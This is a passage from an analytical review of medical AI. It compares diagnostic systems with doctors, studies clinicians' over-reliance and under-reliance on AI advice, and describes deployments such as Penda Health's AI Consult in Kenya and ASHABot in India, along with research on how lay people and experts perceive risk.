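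Both experiments were in English, and Bean and colleagues' participants lived in a country with free health care. A Ghanaian who describes a fever in Twi might get less help from a chatbot, because the model may understand the description less well and its reply may be harder to follow. But a chatbot could help more where people would otherwise rely on a neighbour's guess than where they have a search engine and free appointments. Neither experiment can show which effect is larger.

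### AI and doctors on the same cases

Doctors' caution can also be tested by giving AI and doctors the same cases. Microsoft did this with MAI-DxO, a system presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in *Science* in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

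Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in detail in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work. They turned each published case into a simulated encounter. The doctor or AI saw two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate language model held the full case and revealed a finding only when asked for it. Another graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as correct.

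MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper options and a fifth checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and diagnosed the case correctly for $795.

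The underlying model contributed more to accuracy than the panel did. In the 2025 version, o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with the panel, which also cut the cost of testing by about 40%. The strongest results in 2026 came from newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. An ordinary chatbot may therefore already have much of the system's diagnostic ability.

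Microsoft designed both the system and the test, but the obvious sources of bias do not explain the result. The model o3 graded the diagnoses and also powered the system in 2025. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, their grades differed from o3's on five, and four of those o3 grades were too strict. The researchers also held back the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training ended. The system did about as well on those as on the rest, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the result.

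The choice of doctors is a more serious objection. The 21 physicians in the 2025 version were generalists in the United States and Britain, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. They averaged under 12 minutes per case, and the best of them scored 41%. A hospital's team of specialists would presumably have done much better on the hard cases. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which are closer to what generalists see, and weaker still for a rural clinic without access to a specialist.

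Researchers in Boston tested an older OpenAI model, o1, on the records of 76 real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases using the information available at check-in, compared with 55% for physicians. The model's lead narrowed to between 2% and 10% later in the visit, as more information came in, according to R&D World. With so few patients, some of the 12-point difference at check-in could be due to chance. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the comparison also used only text, so it left out what a doctor learns from images, sounds and the patient's appearance.

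Still, two tests with different cases and models found differences in the same direction, and Microsoft's were very large. A doctor who believes that AI cannot match a generalist's diagnosis from the same written information is probably wrong. The results are also consistent with the poor performance of Bean and colleagues' participants, because the AI in both diagnostic tests received information that a professional had already gathered or that a simulated patient supplied in clinical language. Neither test included a patient's confused first message, where misunderstandings with chatbots begin.

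### When doctors work with AI

Most patients in the surveys wanted a doctor to use AI and make the final decision. A doctor can fail at this by ignoring good advice from the AI or accepting bad advice.

Indirect evidence suggests that doctors ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which Goh and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-4 in 2024. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did very well alone. Some physicians must have failed to get the right answer from the model or to use it. In a later trial by the same group, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care but made them slower. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Doctors may be learning to use AI, or the tools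 may have become easier to use well. But even in 2026, physicians using AI were not reliably more accurate than the AI alone, so their review did not clearly improve its diagnoses.

It is easier to show that people accept bad advice, because researchers can plant errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. The ratings were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they also include the loss of help from right ones. Even so, the very experienced radiologists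 misjudged most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Most of the Indian community health workers expected to recognise an app's errors from their own knowledge, and it is hard to see why they would do better than these radiologists.

Doctors may be too ready to accept advice from any source. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. Explaining an AI's decisions doesn't reliably prevent such errors. *AI Consilium* cites a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate even when they saw visual explanations of its decisions.

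Two experiments with pathologists found much less deference to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right one. Time pressure did not make wrong changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

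In the randomised crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, pathologists did worse because they adopted the AI's error. Across the trial, they improved with AI more often than they got worse. Relying too much on automated advice is known as automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it varies with the task, the interface and who is held accountable.

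The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If a is a doctor's accuracy when the advice is right, b the accuracy when it is wrong and e the tool's error rate, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × b

The lung tool was wrong 2.3% of the time. With advice that was wrong that rarely, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 78% of mammograms correctly (0.977 × 79.7 + 0.023 × 19.8), compared with about 62% at the 30% error rate in their experiment. Both calculations assume that the radiologists respond to correct and incorrect advice as they did in the experiment. The harm from deferring to a tool is therefore small when the tool is rarely wrong and grows with its error rate.

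This gives the African clinicians in *Nteasee* a stronger reason for caution than general doubts about AI. They worried most about a foreign tool that performed worse for African Americans. If the tool also performed worse in their clinics, doctors there would make more mistakes even if they relied on it exactly as doctors abroad do. They might not notice, since the tool would look the same and still be right most of the time.

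### Clinics with few staff or tests

A written case, or vignette, describes a patient whom somebody has already examined. Simulations like Microsoft's also require choosing questions and tests, but they still leave out much of what makes care difficult in a low-resource setting.

In the 2025 version of Microsoft's test, any examination the doctor or AI ordered was available at once. If the original case did not include the result, the simulation made up a realistic one. Physicians ordered about seven tests per patient, and the average bill was $2,963 at American prices. Among language models used without the panel, those that ordered few tests scored between 30% and 50%, while those that ordered many scored 70% to 79%. This is partly because the more capable models also ordered more tests, but the difference suggests that a tool with a high score could do much worse in a clinic that has only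 a thermometer and a few rapid tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider which tests are available locally.

None of the journal's cases involved a healthy patient, so the researchers could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in people who have none. If 10 of every 1,000 people who visit a rural clinic with a cough are seriously ill, a tool that detects nine of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others would cause 99 unnecessary hospital trips. If the clinic has one vehicle and the hospital one doctor, those trips could delay care for the nine patients who need it.

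The patients also came from a narrow range of hospitals. Microsoft's 2026 test took its "typical" cases from a database of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the same hospital that supplied the patients for the test of o1. A system could do very well there without showing that it would suggest malaria when a patient's case called for it. Microsoft plans a study in which patients talk to MAI-DxO directly, but that study will take place at the same hospital.

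Vignettes can also understate the value of AI. Researchers compare AI with doctors, but a rural patient's alternative may be a health worker with a few weeks' training, or nobody at all. A tool that performed worse than a Boston physician could still be better than either. However, a diagnosis is only useful if treatment follows, and none of these experiments tracked whether patients took the right medicine or recovered.

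### Beliefs the experiments support

The public is right to be optimistic that AI can diagnose illness well. German and American AI experts are even more hopeful, and they have better evidence about diagnosis than cautious doctors do. People have much less reason to think that a chatbot will help them decide what to do at home, or that they can tell when its reply is correct. It is reasonable for them to want a doctor to make the final decision, but a doctor's approval protects them less than they probably assume.

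Experts have good reason to warn that users will accept errors and that a tool may fail on patients unlike those its makers studied. The experiments directly support the first warning. On the second, they show how serious such failures would be but not how often they happen, because none compared a tool's accuracy between African patients and others. The experiments give the least support to doctors' view that overtrust mainly affects lay people.

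## AI tools in everyday use in low-resource clinics

An accurate tool can still fail in a clinic with dim rooms, slow internet and long queues. Researchers have studied AI tools in clinics and villages in Thailand, Kenya, Nigeria and India. Staff mostly liked the tools and helped to improve some of them, but none of the studies found that patients recovered better.

### Eye screening in Thailand

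Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. When Google took a screening tool to Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

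Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses had hoped the deep learning system would back them up when doctors dismissed their readings of scans ("They don't believe us," one said) and teach them to read scans better.

The main problem was image quality. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard, a sensible precaution because a blur or dark patch can hide disease. But the nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for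 people without a car or paid time off. Nurses resented this when they could see no sign of disease, and some lost time retaking or editing photographs.

Rejected images can cause most of a clinic's referrals, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 patients come for screening, ten of them have disease that needs a specialist, and the system rejects the images of 20. Of the other 80, eight are ill. A model that detects 90% of disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people would refer about seven of the eight ill patients and four of the 72 healthy ones. If the 20 patients with rejected images are also referred, the total is 31, and about two-thirds of those referrals are due to bad photographs. A more accurate model would barely reduce the total, but a better lamp might reduce it by making fewer photographs unusable.

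The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The researchers responded by changing the referral rule so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared patients some unnecessary trips, but it took up the time of specialists, whose shortage was the reason for the tool. In Arnstein's terms, the nurses were consulted, because their experience led to the change but Google's team made the decision.

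In a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the model was 94.7% accurate and specialists were 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Google's experts were therefore right about the model's accuracy, and the nurses were right that a quick result could help them refer patients who tested positive sooner. Neither group's hopes had much to do with lighting or bandwidth. Beede told MIT Technology Review that patients "didn't really care" whether an AI or a person read their images, and cared more about what the visit would be like. If so, a survey about trust in AI diagnosis would have missed their main concern.

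### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs affordable clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda gave its clinical officers a button to request feedback on a visit from a language model. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to run automatically, while still leaving every decision to the clinician. Whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the entry and returns a green tick, a yellow alert they can choose to open, or a red warning they must acknowledge before continuing.

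*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned about half of the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, judged the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

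The table covers March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avert one error, which together give approximate error rates. For diagnosis, one error averted per 18.1 visits is a drop of 5.5 percentage points. Since that is a 16% reduction, the error rate without the tool must have been about 35%.

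| Errors in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the tool was used. But when two physicians judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The error rates are therefore uncertain, but the difference between the groups is more reliable because the physicians judged both in the same way.

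Patients did not clearly benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the tool's advice had not created a new risk in any of them. Two reports concerned deaths, including that of a baby with a fever and low oxygen. The tool had issued red alerts recommending oxygen for the baby, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the tool did not yet display red alerts reliably.

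All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult said it improved their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. The 21 others who had the tool did not answer and may have been less keen. But one clinician who did answer wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead", and others wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely and suggest medicines they could get. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

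### How clinicians changed the tool, and how Penda changed the clinicians

Clinicians influenced many details of AI Consult. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but moved it earlier after tests showed that by then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. After the launch, clinicians' feedback helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics did not offer. Staff who shadowed clinicians also found that replies were arriving too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

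In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult acted on few of its red warnings, so Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in training sessions and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The software also recorded the warnings that clinicians without the tool would have seen, which let Penda track both groups. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved began at 35% to 40% in both. It fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

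The tool also seemed to reduce treatment errors more once the coaching began, by 13% compared with 4% in the first month. Korom and colleagues treat this as evidence that active support works, but a calculation from their published intervals suggests that a difference this large between the two periods would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly larger before the coaching. The fall in unresolved warnings is stronger evidence that something changed clinicians' behaviour, although Penda fixed the software at about the same time.

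Better adherence to the tool's warnings also does not necessarily mean better care. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and the panel physicians saw only the notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but started recording the answers only after getting the tool would seem to have improved.

### A randomised trial and a second opinion from Nigeria

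After the first study, Korom told TIME that Penda "probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a smaller trial focused on patients' health, which they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and had experts judge whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

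Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. However, the mix of clinics differed between the groups, with one clinic, Zimmerman, supplying 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The tool is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit but may have a small one. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

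Records were again better when clinicians used AI Consult. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of them were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had used the tool. It cost about four US cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, which is unsurprising because they never saw the software.

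The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 72%. These clinicians more often trusted the advice too little, whereas radiologists in laboratory experiments followed wrong suggestions too readily. Some clinicians may have had good reasons they did not write down, such as a medicine being out of stock, but that is unlikely to explain so many cases.

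Individual cases can be more persuasive than such averages. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer heard a whoosh in a baby's heart and credited AI Consult with the discovery. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The officer may well be right about the tool's role, and a trial that counts treatment failures over two weeks could easily miss the benefit to that child. But she cannot know what she would have done without it, and clinicians are unlikely to tell reporters about warnings that made no difference.

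*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better records mean better care at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The study involved 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma. A health worker examined each of 660 patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. For safety, the health workers' plans never affected the patients' treatment.

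The health workers overwhelmingly found the comments helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests supported the examining physicians' assessment. When using the model, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

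The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but chose the helpful ones only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Their satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to the tool's value, and so was the opinion of experts who, unlike the physicians, had not met the patients and saw only the paperwork.

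These results make it risky to judge any such tool by its notes, though they don't prove that AI Consult improved only Penda's records. The tools, staff and patients were different. In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to know whether a model could help "out of the box", whereas Penda had spent months fitting its tool to its clinics. Larger rollouts have already begun. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme that starts in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028 (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). That target tracks only how far the tools spread, so the programme will need other measures to establish whether patients benefit.

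### A chatbot for health workers in Rajasthan

In India, nearly a million women work as ASHAs, community health workers who have three to four weeks of initial training and earn small payments for each task. They take their questions to auxiliary nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training and each supervise several villages. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) describe a WhatsApp chatbot meant to help both groups. They tested it with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in the state of Rajasthan for 107 days in 2024.

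ASHABot uses GPT-4 to answer questions in Hindi, by text or voice, from documents that doctors have checked. If the documents do not contain an answer, it replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three agree, it combines their replies into one answer for the ASHA. Doctors can then approve adding the new information to the documents, so the chatbot should gradually send fewer questions to the nurse-midwives.

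This human support hardly worked. ASHABot could not answer 264 of the ASHAs' 1,612 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives agreed on answers to only 19 of those. These answers took an average of 59 hours to arrive, and by then the ASHA had usually found out some other way. The chatbot sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, and they accepted 1,491.

The nurse-midwives had good reasons for ignoring the rest of the questions. They received no pay or other reward for answering, and some found the questions too basic. Others feared that giving a wrong answer or admitting ignorance on the record would damage their reputation. Many questions lacked essential details, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and the chatbot gave them no way to ask. They had expected the chatbot to save them time. Some valued what they learned from looking up answers, but answering its questions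 was also a new task.

Before the launch, the researchers tested the chatbot with staff from their partner organisation, Khushi Baby, and members of the research team playing the ASHAs and nurse-midwives. These testers could identify wrong answers and overly formal Hindi, but were much less likely to discover that a busy nurse-midwife would ignore her phone, because answering was part of their own job.

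The ASHAs were happier. They could ask the chatbot questions at any hour, including simple or embarrassing ones, without being scolded. One used its explanation of a contraceptive injection to reassure two women who feared it would make them infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning. Another had given two babies each other's vaccines by mistake. She stopped worrying after the chatbot replied that they could have the missed doses the following month. The researchers did not share these conversations with supervisors, so she could ask in private, but her supervisor had no chance to learn of the mistake.

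The ASHAs' trust in the chatbot partly tracked its accuracy. Many began with questions they could already answer and checked the replies against handbooks, nurse-midwives or doctors. Two doctors who reviewed samples before the launch had scored the chatbot's accuracy at 94% and 85%, so a good deal of trust was reasonable. The ASHAs were also reassured that it sometimes answered "I don't know". Over time, however, they checked less, and they tended to believe the chatbot over their nurse-midwife when the two disagreed. Some trusted it because its welcome message mentioned the state government, a reason that didn't depend on how accurate its answers were.

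Like the health workers in Uttar Pradesh, most ASHAs had little basis for detecting the chatbot's errors. The researchers had warned them in training that it could be wrong, but some still did not verify important information. Fear of surveillance limited their use of the chatbot more than doubts about its accuracy did. One avoided asking it about domestic violence because she feared that someone would trace the question to her and the family would suffer.

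Ramjee and colleagues interviewed only people who had used the chatbot regularly, so they probably heard from its keenest users. One ASHA sent almost a third of the messages, and 59% of all messages were follow-up questions the chatbot had suggested. The study did not measure whether ASHAs gave better care or families became healthier.

### Whether involving users made the difference

In each of these places, researchers can show that what users said or did led to particular changes. Thai patients with unreadable scans no longer automatically had to travel, and AI Consult stopped recommending tests that Penda did not offer. An observer can identify such changes from a single deployment, and can also discover obstacles nobody thought to ask about, such as a dark room or a supervisor's fear of looking ignorant.

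It is much harder to show that involving users made the tools more effective or people's trust better calibrated. Google did not keep the old referral rule in some clinics for comparison, and no version of ASHABot was designed without its partner organisation's help. Penda had a comparison group, but the clinicians in it had no tool. The two Kenyan studies therefore measure the effect of AI Consult as a whole, and cannot separate the effect of clinicians' input into its design from that of GPT-4o.

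Penda changed the tool when clinicians reported useless alerts. It also changed how clinicians used the tool, by having coaches show them how many warnings they had left unresolved. Both can increase use, but only the first gives clinicians a say in the design, and coaching could raise trust in a bad tool as easily as in a good one. To separate their effects, Penda could have given some clinicians the original January version and others the version improved by feedback, and coached half of each group. It could then have compared how often the four groups accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, and how their patients fared.

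## Why lay people and experts reach different judgements

A co-design project's options for addressing a disagreement depend on its cause. Telling patients where a tool fails could help if they trust it because they don't know its faults, but not if they know them and have no better source of care. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why lay people and experts disagree about technology, many of them developed for older technologies such as nuclear power. None fits every survey of health AI, and more than one may be true.

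### Feelings about risk

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists developed the psychometric model of risk in the 1970s. Participants rate activities and technologies on qualities such as how new the danger is, whether people accept it voluntarily and how many it could kill at once. These ratings tend to fall into two clusters. "Dread risk" includes qualities such as catastrophic potential and lack of control, while "unknown risk" includes novelty and effects that are hard to observe. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic presented this research as a way for policymakers to anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

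Lay people and experts can agree on the facts and still rate a risk differently. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, describes studies in which expert risk assessors rated technologies on a scale that the researchers left undefined. The experts' ratings were close to the number of deaths each technology causes in a typical year. Lay people gave similar estimates of annual deaths but quite different ratings of "risk". They seemed to also consider things such as whether the technology could cause a catastrophe and whether the danger was fairly distributed. A chatbot whose mistakes fell mostly on one language group could therefore seem riskier to a lay person than to an expert who counted only total errors. In *Nteasee*, however, it was the experts who dwelt on unequal errors.

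People also tend to believe that riskier technologies are less useful. But risk and benefit can be unrelated or even rise together, since people have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both risk and benefit by their general feeling about a technology.

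Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated one of the original experiments with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read texts that presented either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and then rated both again. Those who read that the risks were high rated the benefits lower, and those who read that the benefits were high rated the risks lower. But reading that the benefits were low did not change perceived risk. The researchers did not test whether feelings cause the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, so another mental shortcut could explain it.

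If the link holds for health AI, watching a chatbot give a helpful answer could make people worry less about its errors without learning anything about those errors. Designers who open a workshop with such a demonstration would then influence the opinions they want to collect. The link is only a tendency, though, since most of the public participants in *Nteasee* saw benefits in AI and also had some concern about it.

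In disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food, experts have often rated the risks lower than the public has. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) found the same for nanotechnology. They asked 375 lay people and 46 experts about 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other hazards. Both groups considered asbestos much riskier than nanotechnology, but lay people saw more risk overall. The African pattern, in which experts seem more worried than the public, is therefore not the usual one.

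Nanotechnology provides precedents for public optimism alongside expert caution. Nanowerk's *Some nanotechnology risks worry scientists more than the public* (2007) reported that scientists were more concerned than the public about some of the technology's risks. Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009), in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, concluded that the public's positive attitude came from hope and fascination instead of knowledge, and that people saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening images of what could go wrong. Health AI may have been in a similar position in Africa in 2023, when few people had heard of a patient it had harmed. Such optimism could fade quickly after a well-publicised death.

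Trust in regulators might explain both patterns. Siegrist told Nanowerk (2007) that experts had more trust than the public in government agencies to protect people from nanotechnology, and in the study, experts with more confidence in the agencies saw less risk. Many of the experts on African health doubted that anyone would hold foreign developers to account. If low trust in oversight raises perceived risk, experts would worry less than the public where they trust the regulator and more where they do not. Researchers could test this conjecture by asking both African groups how well they think the authorities oversee health AI.

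### Knowledge of AI

According to the "knowledge deficit" view, people fear a technology because they do not understand it, so education should make them more accepting. The evidence is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite a comparison in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did, and a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, suggests one reason: people with more computer knowledge may see algorithms as fairer but may also be more aware of what happens to their personal data.

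Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) challenged the deficit view in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. By receptivity they mean people's inclination to use AI. Most people they polled expected those who know more about AI to want it more, and all 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers. The researchers measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions in six of their seven studies, and with an index of each country's AI talent in the other.

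| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published data for 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI products and companies | Countries with less AI talent were more receptive |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | Lower scorers were more willing |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | Lower scorers reported more use |
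| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks | Lower scorers preferred AI more and found it more "magical" |
| 5 | 1,000 online respondents | General interest in AI products | Lower scorers were slightly more interested and felt more awe |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person for 26 tasks | Lower scorers preferred AI more, but less so for objective tasks |
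| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a person for ten tasks | The direction depended on the type of task |

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who does not know how a program can write a love poem may be awed by it, while someone who knows that it works from patterns in text is less impressed. In Study 7, the researchers therefore compared tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, with tasks that don't, such as checking facts. On average, people who answered five more of the 17 questions correctly rated their preference for AI about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale for the first kind of task and about 0.4 points higher for the second.

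Lower scorers were keener to use AI than higher scorers, even though in Study 5 they feared it more and thought it less capable. A patient's willingness to try a health chatbot may therefore be poor evidence that the patient believes its answers.

The effect may also be weaker for chatbots than for other tools. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed Study 3 and found a strong link for less familiar products, such as image generators and apps for meditation or sleep. An increase of one standard deviation in AI knowledge was associated with 32% lower odds of having tried such a product. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and statistically significant only with some choices of control variables.

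Applying these results to doctors and patients requires a further assumption, because Tully and colleagues compared consumers with one another, not with professionals. If their theory carried over to medicine, AI experts should be keener than the public on software that reads scans, but less keen on software that comforts people. The German survey fits only the first prediction. Its experts were much more favourable than the public to AI diagnosis, but no less favourable to AI as a conversation partner in elderly care.

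Knowledge of medicine may have a different effect from knowledge of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites research suggesting that people familiar with a task may be less willing to let AI take it over. That could explain why the West African specialists worried about AI's accuracy even though few had any training in it. But the community health workers in Uttar Pradesh also knew the work, and most of them trusted the app.

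Tully and colleagues also did not teach anyone about AI, so they could not show that learning about it reduces enthusiasm. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants' average trust in chatbots' advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5 during the project, while their general attitude to AI improved from 3.23 to 3.59. The project may not have caused these changes, but they show that people can come to trust a chatbot's advice less while liking AI more. The fall in trust would count as a failure for an education programme that aimed only to raise acceptance, even if participants had become better at spotting bad advice.

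### Different comparisons

Fischhoff points out that people accept options that carry risks, rather than the risks themselves. Nuclear power may seem acceptable compared with other ways of generating electricity, but unacceptable compared with using less electricity. In health care, a doctor may compare an AI tool with a good consultation, while a patient may compare it with whatever care is available.

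An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a tool leads its users to the right course of action 70% of the time. A clinician manages 85% but is within reach for only 40% of people. The other 60% look after themselves and get it right 50% of the time. The average person's present accuracy is:

(0.40 × 85%) + (0.60 × 50%) = 34% + 30% = 64%

The tool is 6 points better than what the average user has now and 15 points worse than what the clinician expects of good care. The user and the clinician could both know these figures and still disagree about whether the tool is good enough.

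If everyone switched to the tool, the average would also combine a 20-point gain in accuracy for people without a clinician with a 15-point loss for people who have one. If only people without a clinician used it, overall accuracy would rise to (0.40 × 85%) + (0.60 × 70%) = 76%. The patient's optimism would then be sound advice for people without a clinician, and the clinician's caution for those who have one.

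This result depends on the tool working well for people who live far from a clinic. If poor translation or missing local data reduced its accuracy for them below 50%, they would be better off without it. The 70% must also refer to what people do after using the tool, because the chatbots in the British experiment identified far more conditions alone than people did when using them.

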